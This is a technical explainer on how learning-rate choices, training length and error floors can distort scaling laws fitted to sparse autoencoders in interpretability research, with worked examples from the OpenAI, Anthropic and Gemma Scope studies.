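# Methodological pitfalls in fitting scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

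## What does a scaling law for sparse autoencoders say?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network, its subject model, as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, use SAEs because a single neuron in a language model often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to interpret. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. SAEs try to recover those directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million dictionary items on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found items that respond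 to the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and transit infrastructure.

Bigger dictionaries reconstruct the subject model's activity more accurately but take more computing power to train. Since 2024 researchers have described this trade-off with scaling laws, short formulas that relate reconstruction error to dictionary size or to the computing power used in training. The fitted numbers depend on the activity under study, how the researchers trained the SAEs, and how they measured the error. The curve alone does not show how much each of these contributes.

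### Encoder, decoder and error

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. An SAE usually works on activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Call one such vector x and its length d. In the older ReLU design, the SAE computes

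z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder, on the first line, subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x, multiplies the result by the n-row matrix W_enc, adds a second offset, and replaces negative values with zero (the ReLU function). The resulting n numbers, z, are the activations of the SAE's hidden units, or latents. Each row of W_enc is the direction that one latent responds to, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the output. The decoder, on the second line, adds up the columns of W_dec, weighted by the latents' activations, to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

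The number n is the width of the SAE, and it is normally many times larger than d. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models, has widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 for activations with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists widths up to a million.

Sparsity is the number of latents active on an input, written L0. A ReLU SAE reaches it indirectly. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations, and the researcher adjusts λ until L0 comes out about right. The TopK design removes the penalty and sets the sparsity directly:

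z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, the decoder stays the same, and training minimises the squared error alone. Controlling k exactly matters a good deal for scaling studies. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Layer TopK* that under a sparsity penalty, L0 shifts as the dictionary grows, which mixes the effects of width and sparsity.

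Squared error has no natural scale, so most studies divide it by the squared error from predicting the mean activation for every input. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which some papers call normalized mean squared error. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

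Interpretability researchers want latents that correspond to real concepts, and low reconstruction error is a proxy for this. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input with a single active latent, without explaining anything, by having a latent for every possible direction.

### Power laws and floors

The simplest scaling law for width n is a power law, error = A·n^(−α), where the width exponent α sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives log error = log A − α log n, a straight line with slope −α, so researchers plot both axes on logarithmic scales and look for a line. Zhuo and colleagues give a recent example from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs. With sparsity fixed, their FVU fell as width to the power −0.16 between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer, so each doubling of width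 removed about 11 percent of the error. At that rate, halving the error requires a dictionary about 76 times as wide. Exponents of this size are common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports values between 0.12 and 0.18 for SAEs on text embeddings, rising with k.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives a power law for the error from the frequencies of concepts. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs on a fraction of inputs proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that one latent is enough to reconstruct one feature. The best use of n latents is then to cover the n most common features. The remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer features, and summing i^(−(1+α)) from n upward gives a total proportional to n^(−α). The derivation assumes that features lie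 at right angles and that each latent serves a single feature, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

They also show how a power law could arise even when an SAE finds only a small share of the features. Some features may be curved surfaces, such as circles, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to the same surface, though each addition helps less. If these gains shrink slowly enough, the optimal SAE uses most of its latents on a few common surfaces. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features while its loss kept falling. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence about how many concepts the SAE has found.

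Many fitted laws add a constant to the power law, giving error = A·n^(−α) + floor. The first term is the reducible error, and the floor is the level that the total error approaches as width grows. On log-log axes, the floor turns the straight line into a curve that starts steep and flattens. The slope at any width is −α times the reducible share of the error, so if the floor makes up half of the error, the curve falls half as fast as it would without the floor. Fitting a straight line to such points gives an effective exponent that understates α and depends on the widths measured.

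### Training to convergence or to a budget

An SAE's error depends on both its width and how long it trains, so researchers must decide when to stop each run before fitting a curve. They use two protocols to decide this.

In the L(N) protocol, the researcher trains an SAE of each width until its error stops improving, within some tolerance, and plots final error against width. The curve shows how well a dictionary of a given size can reconstruct the activations under a given training method, regardless of compute. Training to convergence takes considerable compute because wider SAEs need more tokens.

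In the L(C) protocol, the researcher fixes a compute budget, tries many combinations of width and training length within it, and records the lowest error. Repeating this for larger budgets traces a frontier, which the researcher can use to choose the width and training length for a given budget. Most runs on the frontier stop well before convergence, because a wider SAE with less training reaches a lower error than a narrower one trained to convergence. The method comes from planning language-model training. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied it to SAEs on a four-layer transformer. They noted that an SAE's compute grows with the product of width and training steps, and swept over both. Their loss combined squared error with the sparsity penalty, so their curves are not directly comparable with plots of FVU at fixed k.

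The choice of protocol can reverse a comparison between SAE designs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) introduces an SAE made of many small "expert" SAEs and a router that sends each activation to just one of them. On GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents, this Switch design often matched the error of an ordinary TopK SAE with roughly a tenth of the compute. At equal width and trained to convergence, it did worse, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. Mudide and colleagues suspect that several experts learn copies of the same feature, which wastes part of the width. A claim that one design "scales better" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the designs are compared by compute or by width.

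### The reference study

Most later studies compare their results with those of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and increase in size up to GPT-4 itself. They took residual-stream activations from late in each network, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, on passages of 64 tokens. Before training, they centred each vector and scaled it to length one. They swept learning rates at small widths and extrapolated the trend to large ones, and they used an auxiliary loss to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

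Gao and colleagues drew both kinds of curve. For L(C), the ICLR 2025 version of their paper gives the fit 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), where C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Ten times the compute removes about 18 percent of the loss above the 0.09 floor. The smallest SAEs did not lie on this trend. Gao and colleagues nonetheless call the compute frontier "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Lower loss makes a language model better because the model is used for its predictions, but an SAE is used for its latents, and a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach by loosening the bottleneck. Training to convergence removes a different confounding factor, so this objection applies equally to L(N), since it concerns any comparison of error across widths.

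Their best-known result is a joint law for error at convergence, fitted to the GPT-4 SAEs, with width n and sparsity k as inputs:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The logarithms are natural, and the fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first exponential is the reducible error and the second is the floor. Here α is only a constant that sets the overall level. The coefficient γ describes the interaction between width and sparsity, and is unrelated to the outlier ratio of a set of activations, which is also written γ.

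*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) writes the same law in a more readable form, A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k). The width exponent α(k) equals −(β_n + γ log k), or 0.017 + 0.042 log k with the fitted values. It is 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.221 at k = 128, so loss falls faster with width when more latents may fire at once. The floor B(k) falls from 0.199 at k = 32 to 0.177 at k = 128.

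For an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active, log n is 10.397 and log k is 3.466. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.901 − 0.177 − 1.513 = −1.289, which gives a reducible error of 0.2755. The second is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives a floor of 0.1990. The predicted error is their sum, 0.4745, so the SAE would leave a little under half of the variance unexplained. The published coefficients are rounded, which alone could shift the total by slightly more than 0.01.

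The same calculation at other widths, with k still at 32, shows how much the floor matters:

| Width n | Predicted error | Reducible share of the error | Local slope, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.631 | 68% | 0.111 |
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 58% | 0.094 |
| 524,288 | 0.375 | 47% | 0.076 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.299 | 33% | 0.054 |

The width exponent is 0.163 in every row, but the slope measured on the plot is always smaller and halves between the first row and the last. The last row is an extrapolation because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence and left it out of the L(N) series.

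They had expected the error to fall toward zero, since a large enough SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly, but the fits were substantially worse without a constant term, or floor. Their tentative explanation is that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, some of them close to pure noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random Gaussian vectors and found a width exponent of about 0.04, against roughly 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. A component that shrinks this slowly looks flat over any practical range of widths, so the fitted floor may be a slow decline that the formula represents as a constant. It is a separate problem whether a given set of measurements can identify the floor at all.

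Gao and colleagues note that the law holds only while k is small compared with the activation dimension d, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. On GPT-2 small, where d = 768, the trends bend noticeably at k = 512. They also report that larger subject models need wider SAEs to reach the same error and have worse exponents. Zaher and colleagues add that the joint law comes from a single layer of GPT-4, so its coefficients describe only that layer.

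### What researchers use the laws for

The most direct use of a scaling law is planning. In 2024, Anthropic said it aimed to run small experiments and extrapolate the trends to choose settings for large runs. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used a compute frontier to set the number of training steps for their 34-million-latent SAE, and a fitted trend in the best learning rate to narrow the range of rates they searched. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) study how to store fewer activations. They fit explained variance with a ceiling, a term for width and a term for the effective amount of data, and conclude that replaying a modest set of activations can cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss.

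Their measurements also show how a bent curve misleads someone choosing an SAE's width. On a layer of Llama-3.1 8B, doubling the width from 64,000 to 128,000 latents raised the best explained variance by 0.008 when each SAE trained on 128 million tokens, and by 0.017 when each trained on 1.28 billion. The wider SAE was undertrained in the shorter runs, so someone who saw only those runs would conclude that extra width had nearly stopped helping and would choose the smaller SAE.

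Researchers also use scaling curves to rank designs. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU SAEs at 128 active latents and reported a steeper line for TopK, which implies that its advantage grows with scale. Such rankings are sensitive to small errors because the slopes are so small. For example, an effective exponent of 0.10, measured between the two ends of a sixteenfold range of widths, drops to about 0.08 if the widest SAE performs 5 percent worse than it should, perhaps because its settings suited a narrower one. A difference of that size between two designs may only reflect better tuning of one of them at large widths.

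Extrapolating to dictionary sizes that nobody has trained magnifies these errors. Suppose that Gao and colleagues' joint law is exactly right and the target error is 0.30 with 32 active latents. A straight line that matches the curve's height and slope at 32,768 latents gives a required width of about 4.2 million, but the curve gives 15.7 million. For a target of 0.19, the straight line still gives a finite width, although under the law no dictionary is wide enough. Researchers can also make the reverse mistake. If poor training raises the error of wide SAEs, their points flatten the plot just as an error floor would, and the fitted constant then reflects a training defect that looks like a property of the subject model.

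The learning rate at each width, the length of training, and the number of dead latents can all bend a curve in these ways. So can the error measure, the sparsity at which error is measured, the layer and scaling of the activations, and the formula fitted to the points.

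## How should the learning rate change with width?

Training adjusts an SAE's weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. If the rate is too high, the weights overshoot, and the error settles higher than necessary or grows without limit. If it is too low, the error falls so slowly that the run ends, or seems to have levelled off, before the SAE is as good as it could be. Researchers look for the best rate with a sweep, in which they train copies of the same SAE at several rates and choose the rate that gives the lowest error.

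The best learning rate depends on the SAE's width. If a researcher uses one rate for every width in a series, some of the SAEs will be better tuned than others, which will affect the fitted exponent. *LpWM* (2026), a study of sparse representations in models that learn to predict their environment, raises the same concern about those models. With a single rate, differences between widths can reflect how well each model was optimised instead of the quality of what it learned.

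### The inverse-square-root rule

The main measurement for SAEs comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs to convergence at six widths, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, with seven learning rates per width between roughly 0.0001 and 0.0032. The largest rate that still converged fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, which amounts to a factor of 5.7 over this 32-fold range of widths.

This rule describes the largest learning rate that converges, which may not be the one with the lowest error. Gao and colleagues also fitted power laws to learning rates on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, averaging over values of k. They caution that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the sweeps were coarse and the number of tokens a run needs depends on its learning rate. They extrapolated the trend to large SAEs. An SAE with 16 million latents is 256 times as wide as the widest one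 in the six-width sweep, so its rate under the rule is 1/16 as high. If the true power were −0.4 instead of −0.5, that rate would be too low by a factor of about 1.7.

A rough argument suggests why the power might be close to one half. Each input activates k of the n latents, so in a batch of B tokens an average latent fires on kB/n of them, and only those tokens contribute to its gradient. As n grows, the noise in that gradient therefore grows relative to the signal as √(n/(kB)). Nearly all SAE recipes use Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, even when its gradient is weak or noisy. Reducing the learning rate by the same factor as the noise grows makes it proportional to √(kB/n). This argument ignores the large differences between common and rare latents, but a sweep could test its prediction that, at a fixed width, the best learning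 rate rises with both k and the batch size.

The best learning rate also depends on the training protocol. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for L(N) was about four times smaller than for L(C). Large steps help a run that will stop early, but a run that continues to convergence needs small steps to settle. Rates tuned on short pilot runs will therefore be too high for SAEs trained to convergence. If the rate is too high by the same factor at every width, and this raises the loss equally at each width, the whole curve moves up and its slope stays the same.

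The learning rate is harder to tune in studies that train every width on the same number of tokens, because the narrow SAEs may be close to convergence while the wide ones are far from it. The best learning rate is lower for wider SAEs but higher for those further from convergence, so the 1/√n rule may not hold here.

### Anthropic's sweeps

Anthropic's April 2024 sweep over width and training steps held the learning rate, batch size and other optimisation settings fixed. Lindsey and colleagues warned that tuning the learning rate jointly with width and steps might change the scaling trends, though they expected many of the qualitative patterns to apply broadly. A training recipe in the same update varies the learning rate according to scaling laws and lists 0.00005 as a reasonable default.

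For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues again swept width and training steps at a fixed learning rate. They then swept the learning rate at the best combination of width and steps for each of several compute budgets. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute, and they extrapolated this trend to larger runs.

This procedure chooses the width and training length at a fixed learning rate and tunes the rate afterwards, so the tuning doesn't correct any bias the fixed rate introduced into the first choice. For instance, if the rate was too high for wide SAEs, the sweep would have underestimated how well they can perform and favoured narrower SAEs trained for longer. A joint sweep would avoid this but would require many more runs.

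Width and training steps both grow with the compute budget, so the trend in compute does not directly test the 1/√n rule. If the two grew equally fast, width would rise as the square root of compute, and under a 1/√n rule the best learning rate would fall as compute to the power −1/4. Templeton and colleagues found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, which would make the fall slightly steeper. Any separate effect of run length on the best learning rate would also change the exponent.

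### How a fixed rate bends the curve

The size of the distortion follows from two assumptions. The first is that the best rate η* falls as n^(−1/2). The second is that near the best rate, the logarithm of the error rises with the square of the distance in log learning rate:

log E(n, η) = log E*(n) + q·(log η − log η*(n))²

Here E*(n) is the error at the best rate, q measures how sharply the error rises away from it, and all logarithms are natural. Suppose a researcher tunes the rate at width n₀ and uses it everywhere. At width n the distance from the best rate is ½·log(n/n₀), so

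log E(n) = log E*(n) + (q/4)·(log(n/n₀))²

The extra term grows with the square of log width. If the well-tuned errors follow a pure power law with exponent α, the measured points lie on a parabola. A straight line fitted to them at widths evenly spaced on a log scale from n₀ to Rn₀ gives an exponent of α − (q/4)·log R.

Suppose q = 0.02, so that doubling the learning rate from its best setting raises the error by about 1 percent. Suppose also that the true α is 0.16, the widths span a factor of 64, and the rate is tuned at the narrow end. The widest SAE then trains at 8 times its best rate, and its error is 9 percent too high. The fitted exponent is about 0.14. The local slope falls from 0.16 at the narrow end to 0.12 at the wide end, and a floor produces the same kind of flattening.

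Tuning the learning rate on the widest SAEs reverses the bias in the slope. The narrow SAEs then train at rates that are too low, so their errors are too high and the curve falls too steeply. The table shows what a researcher would infer in each case from data that have no floor.

| Where the rate was tuned | α from a straight line | α from a fit with a floor | Fitted floor, as a share of the narrowest SAE's error |
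|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest width | 0.14 | 0.21 | 25% |
| Middle width (8 times the narrowest) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Widest width | 0.18 | 0.24 | 16% |

In all three cases the parabola has the same curvature, and only its slope depends on the width at which the learning rate is tuned. Tuning at a middle width gives the right exponent when a straight line is fitted, but adding a floor to the fit still gives a false one. In each case the fit with a floor matches the parabola to within about 0.2 percent, less than the noise in most experiments, so the mistake would not show up as a poor fit. The estimate of α is also less accurate with a floor than with a straight line.

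These numbers depend on q, and the bias in the slope is proportional to it. With q = 0.05 and tuning at the narrow end, the fitted exponent would be about 0.11. The parabola also underestimates the harm from rates that are too high, because training stops converging above a certain rate. A series tuned on narrow SAEs may therefore be affected more than the table suggests.

Retraining the widest SAE at half the learning rate is a simple way to test whether the rate was too high. In the example where the rate was tuned on narrow SAEs, this would lower the widest SAE's error by almost 5 percent, whereas a well-tuned SAE would get slightly worse.

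Scaling the learning rate with width removes most of the problem even if the rule is only roughly right. If the assumed power is off by 0.1, the extra term is 25 times smaller than with a fixed rate, because the penalty depends on the square of the mismatch. Gao and colleagues scaled their rates, so such mistuning is unlikely to account for much of the floor in their joint law unless the error rises far more sharply than assumed here.

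### Grids that miss the best rate

A coarse sweep does less harm than a fixed rate. If neighbouring rates on the grid differ by a factor of two and the best rate lies inside the grid, some grid point is within a factor of 1.4 of the best rate. With q = 0.02, the coarse grid then raises the error by at most 0.24 percent.

The error increases more when the best rate lies outside the grid. Suppose the lowest rate in the sweep is best for an SAE 8 times as wide as the narrowest. The sweep finds the best rate up to that width, but every wider SAE trains at the lowest rate, which is too high for it. At 64 times the narrowest width, the rate is 2.8 times too high and the error is about 2 percent too high. The curve is straight at first and then flattens, again as if approaching a floor. A researcher can rule this out by checking that the best rate tested at each width has worse rates both above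 and below it.

Comparisons between designs also depend on this check, because the sweeps often differ. Gao and colleagues swept four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0004 for their ReLU baselines, and three from 0.000025 to 0.0001 for Gated and ProLU SAEs, two designs that change how latents switch on. If the best rates for these designs also fall as 1/√n, they change by a factor of 5.7 over a 32-fold range of widths. The Gated and ProLU grids span only a factor of four, which is too narrow to cover the best rates across that range. The ReLU grid spans a factor of eight, which would be enough if it were centred on the right values. Mistuned baselines could make the TopK line look steeper or shallower relative to theirs, depending on the widths at which the grids included a rate close to the best one.

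### Batch size, schedules, clipping and averaging

A learning rate from one study usually needs retuning before it can be used in another, because the best value depends on other training settings. Batch size, the number of tokens averaged in each step, varies widely between SAE studies. Earlier groups typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 131,072 for most experiments. They found that batch size strongly affected L(C) but had little effect on L(N) on GPT-2 small, provided the other optimisation settings suited the batch size.

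Anthropic's defaults changed in the same way. The default learning rate was 0.00005 in April 2024, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096. By January 2025, an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, gave 0.0002 with batches of 32,768. The rate rose fourfold while the batch size rose 8- or 16-fold, which is close to the square-root relation suggested above. But Anthropic had also changed the initialisation, so this is weak evidence for that relation.

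Labs also differ in how they change the learning rate during a run. Stevens notes in a practical guide to training SAEs that Anthropic lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of training, OpenAI used no decay, and Google raised the rate gradually at the start. Decay lets a run take large steps early and still settle at the end, so the best starting rate with decay may be higher than the best constant rate. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the tokens needed for convergence. In the earlier version of their paper, however, they listed learning-rate scheduling among the changes that could greatly improve optimisation, and said that lower rates seemed to leave fewer dead latents.

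Gradient clipping limits the overall size of the gradient before each step. Gao and colleagues needed it to keep training stable at higher learning rates on GPT-4 activations, but did not use it on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially changed L(C) but not L(N). A fixed clipping threshold may also restrain the early steps of wide SAEs more than those of narrow ones, because reconstruction loss at the start of training grew with the number of latents under Anthropic's April 2024 initialisation. The Anthropic team suggested that a better initialisation might make clipping unnecessary.

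Gao and colleagues also evaluated their SAEs using a running average of the weights, which made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate by allowing somewhat higher values. In the formula above, averaging lowers q when the rate is too high, so a fixed rate would bend the curve a little less. If only one of two designs uses weight averaging, the same mistuned rate will distort their curves by different amounts.

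### Defaults in open-source libraries

Many researchers train SAEs with public code, and its defaults may determine whether the learning rate changes with width. In EleutherAI's sparsify library, the default rate is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of latents, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. If a user sets the rate by hand, the library applies that rate at every activation site, even where the SAEs differ in width.

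*Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, describes another widely available library, which has a separate training routine for each SAE design. Pach, Karthik and colleagues used this library in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, and their copy of the code contains two very different default learning rates. For TopK SAEs, the rate is 0.0002/√(n/16,384), and a comment cites Gao and colleagues' sweep. For ReLU SAEs trained with a routine modelled on Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the rate is 0.001 at every width.

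From 16,384 to about a million latents, these defaults lower the TopK learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.000025 but leave the ReLU rate at 0.001. If the best ReLU rate also falls with width, and 0.001 is not already too low for the narrow SAEs, the ReLU curve will flatten because the learning rate becomes too high as width grows. TopK would then appear to scale better even if the two designs had the same exponent. The ReLU default is also 20 times Anthropic's suggested 0.00005, although the two numbers are not directly comparable because batch size and activation scaling differ.

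The TopK default is also limited, because it turns a rule about the largest learning rate that converges into a recommended rate, and it doesn't vary with run length or batch size. An error in the constant 0.0002 would mostly raise the curve without changing its slope, whereas an error in the exponent would change the slope.

SAELens, a third library, leaves the choice to the user. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, lists the learning rate with the settings for the whole run, separately from those for the SAE itself. A user who changes the width must therefore remember to change the rate too.

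### Learning-rate transfer across widths

Maximal-update parametrization (μP) is a more systematic approach for other neural networks. It rescales the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that training behaves similarly at every width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that in ordinary training, the size of each update relative to the weights changes with width, so the best rate must be found again at each size. Under μP this ratio stays roughly constant. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) describes the same aim in terms of the typical size of a layer's outputs, their changes and their gradients. A researcher can then tune the rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

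There appears to be no published test of μP on SAEs, and the nearest work concerns different kinds of network. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* covers networks in which most of the weights are zero, whereas an SAE has dense weights and sparse activations. *LpWM* involves sparse representations, and the best learning rate there usually carried over between widths. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that μP works for networks made only of linear layers, so the proof does not cover the ReLU and TopK steps of an SAE.

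It is also unclear how μP would scale the learning rate. With Adam, μP makes a layer's rate inversely proportional to its fan-in, the number of inputs each unit receives. An SAE's encoder has a fan-in of d, the activation dimension, which stays the same as the dictionary grows, so its rate would not change. The decoder has a fan-in of n, so its rate would fall as 1/n. In a TopK SAE, however, only k of those n inputs are nonzero at a time, so the decoder adds up k terms however wide the dictionary is, which suggests keeping its rate constant too. Neither version gives the 1/√n that Gao and colleagues measured. If the argument about noisy gradients is right, this is because μP controls the size of updates, while the problem in a wider SAE is that each latent receives less data.

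Training to convergence also complicates learning rate transfer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer under μP works mainly in the early stages of training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) calls the transfer of the best rate a heuristic without guarantees. L(N) studies depend on the late stages of training, where transfer is least reliable, and Anthropic's SAE recipe has no weight decay to adjust.

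*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* also points to evidence that ordinary initialisation with a separately scaled learning rate for each layer works at least as well as full μP. Researchers could try this on SAEs by sweeping the encoder and decoder rates separately at three or four widths to see how each layer's best rate changes with width.

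## How long must each autoencoder be trained?

Even with the right learning rate at every width, a scaling curve flattens if the wide SAEs stop training too early. Many studies train every SAE in a series on the same number of tokens, which favours the narrow ones. In a TopK SAE with n latents, the average latent learns from only a fraction k/n of the tokens, so with the same k, the average latent in an SAE 64 times as wide gets one sixty-fourth as many training examples. The extra latents in a wide SAE also tend to represent rarer features, which occur in fewer tokens.

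### Tokens to convergence

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with its width n, as about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4. These exponents imply that the widest SAE in their learning-rate sweep, which covered a 32-fold range of widths, needs 8 to 9.5 times as many tokens as the narrowest. An SAE 64 times as wide needs about 12 times the tokens at an exponent of 0.6 and 15 times at 0.65. Compute grows with the product of width and tokens, so at 0.65 the wider SAE takes about 950 times as much compute to train.

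Part of this growth may come from the learning rate. If the rate falls as 1/√n and smaller steps mean a run needs proportionally more of them, the number of tokens needed would grow as n^0.5 for that reason alone. It also depends on the activations. On GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens.

The number of training examples needed for convergence cannot grow more slowly than n forever. At an exponent of 0.65, the number of examples per latent falls as n^(−0.35), so an SAE 64 times as wide converges with less than a quarter as many examples per latent. If this continued, each latent in a sufficiently wide SAE would have to learn from almost no examples, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must break at some point. They allow for an exponent very slightly below 1, because an infinitely wide TopK SAE is already optimal under their initialisation,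 but they expect this effect to be negligible at realistic widths.

The frequency model of Michaud and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the n-th most common feature occurs on a fraction of tokens proportional to n^(−(1+α)), the number of tokens needed to see it a fixed number of times is proportional to n^(1+α), which grows faster than linearly. Extrapolating the 0.65 exponent to much wider SAEs therefore risks stopping their training too early.

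Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. On this trend, it would need about 37 times as many tokens as the widest SAE in the learning-rate sweep. They plotted its best checkpoint separately. Including it in the L(N) fit would have added an undertrained point at the wide end, where a single point has the most influence on the slope.

### How a shared budget flattens the curve

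A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let E*(n) be the error that an SAE of width n would reach with unlimited training, and let T*(n) be the number of tokens it needs to come within a fraction ε of that error. Suppose the remaining excess shrinks in proportion to 1/T:

E(n, T) = E*(n)·(1 + ε·T*(n)/T)

If T*(n) grows as n^0.65 and every SAE trains on the same T tokens, the excess also grows as n^0.65. The table shows the effect for widths spanning a factor of 64, with ε = 1 percent, a true exponent of 0.16 and no floor.

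| Widest SAE that the shared budget brings within 1% | Excess error of the narrowest SAE | Excess error of the widest SAE | Exponent from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrowest in the series | 1% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 8 times the narrowest | 0.3% | 4% | 0.15 |
| 64 times the narrowest | 0.07% | 1% | 0.16 |

In the first row, the local slope falls from 0.15 at the narrow end to 0.08 at the wide end. A power law with a floor, drawn through the first, middle and last points, has an exponent of 0.26 and a floor at 37 percent of the narrowest SAE's error. It misses the points in between by less than 0.7 percent, so the false floor would be hard to detect from the quality of the fit. If the excess shrinks more slowly, as 1/√T, the straight-line exponent in the first row is 0.15, because the error then depends less on run length.

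A direct test is to train every run for twice as long. In the first row, this would lower the widest SAE's error by 6.5 percent and the narrowest SAE's by 0.5 percent. The SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues, described earlier, showed the same pattern, with longer training roughly doubling the measured benefit of extra width.

Training every SAE on the same number of tokens does little harm if that number is enough for the widest one. Across seven widths, each double the last, this takes only about a third more compute than scaling tokens as n^0.65, because the narrow SAEs use so little compute. Scaling the tokens leaves the same fractional excess loss at every width only if the assumed exponent is right. In that case, the excess raises the curve without changing its slope.

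### Token budgets in published SAEs

Public collections of SAEs can mislead as scaling data because their token budgets rarely follow the convergence trend. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google's first large release, used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 latents, 8 billion for widths from 32,768 to 524,288, and 16 billion for about a million latents. The widest SAEs had 64 times the width of the narrowest but got only 4 times the tokens, while the GPT-4 trend calls for about 15 times. From 32,768 to 524,288 latents, the budget stayed constant, while the trend calls for a sixfold increase. All of these SAEs also trained at the same learning rate.

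These budgets could still be long enough. Every width would have converged if the GPT-4 exponent holds for Gemma and the narrowest SAE needs no more than about 0.84 billion tokens. Some evidence suggests that it needs fewer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and two other language models with budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. With about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens scored close to the one trained on 500 million. However, the score measures how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions, and it can hide differences in squared error. The comparison also cannot show whether SAEs improve after 500 million tokens.

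*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely kept its predecessor's training method, again using one learning rate and one batch size for all widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents. A scaling law fitted to either collection would combine the effects of width, learning rate and training length.

Smaller studies often train all their SAEs on the same small number of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which studies how latents change with dictionary size, trained all its GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. In its Gemma-2-2B experiments, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained standard SAEs with widths from 16,000 to 524,000 on about 50 million tokens, and included Gemma Scope SAEs for comparison. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 80 times as many tokens at the narrowest width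 and 160 times as many at the widest, so the difference in training alone could produce a gap between the two sets that grows with width.

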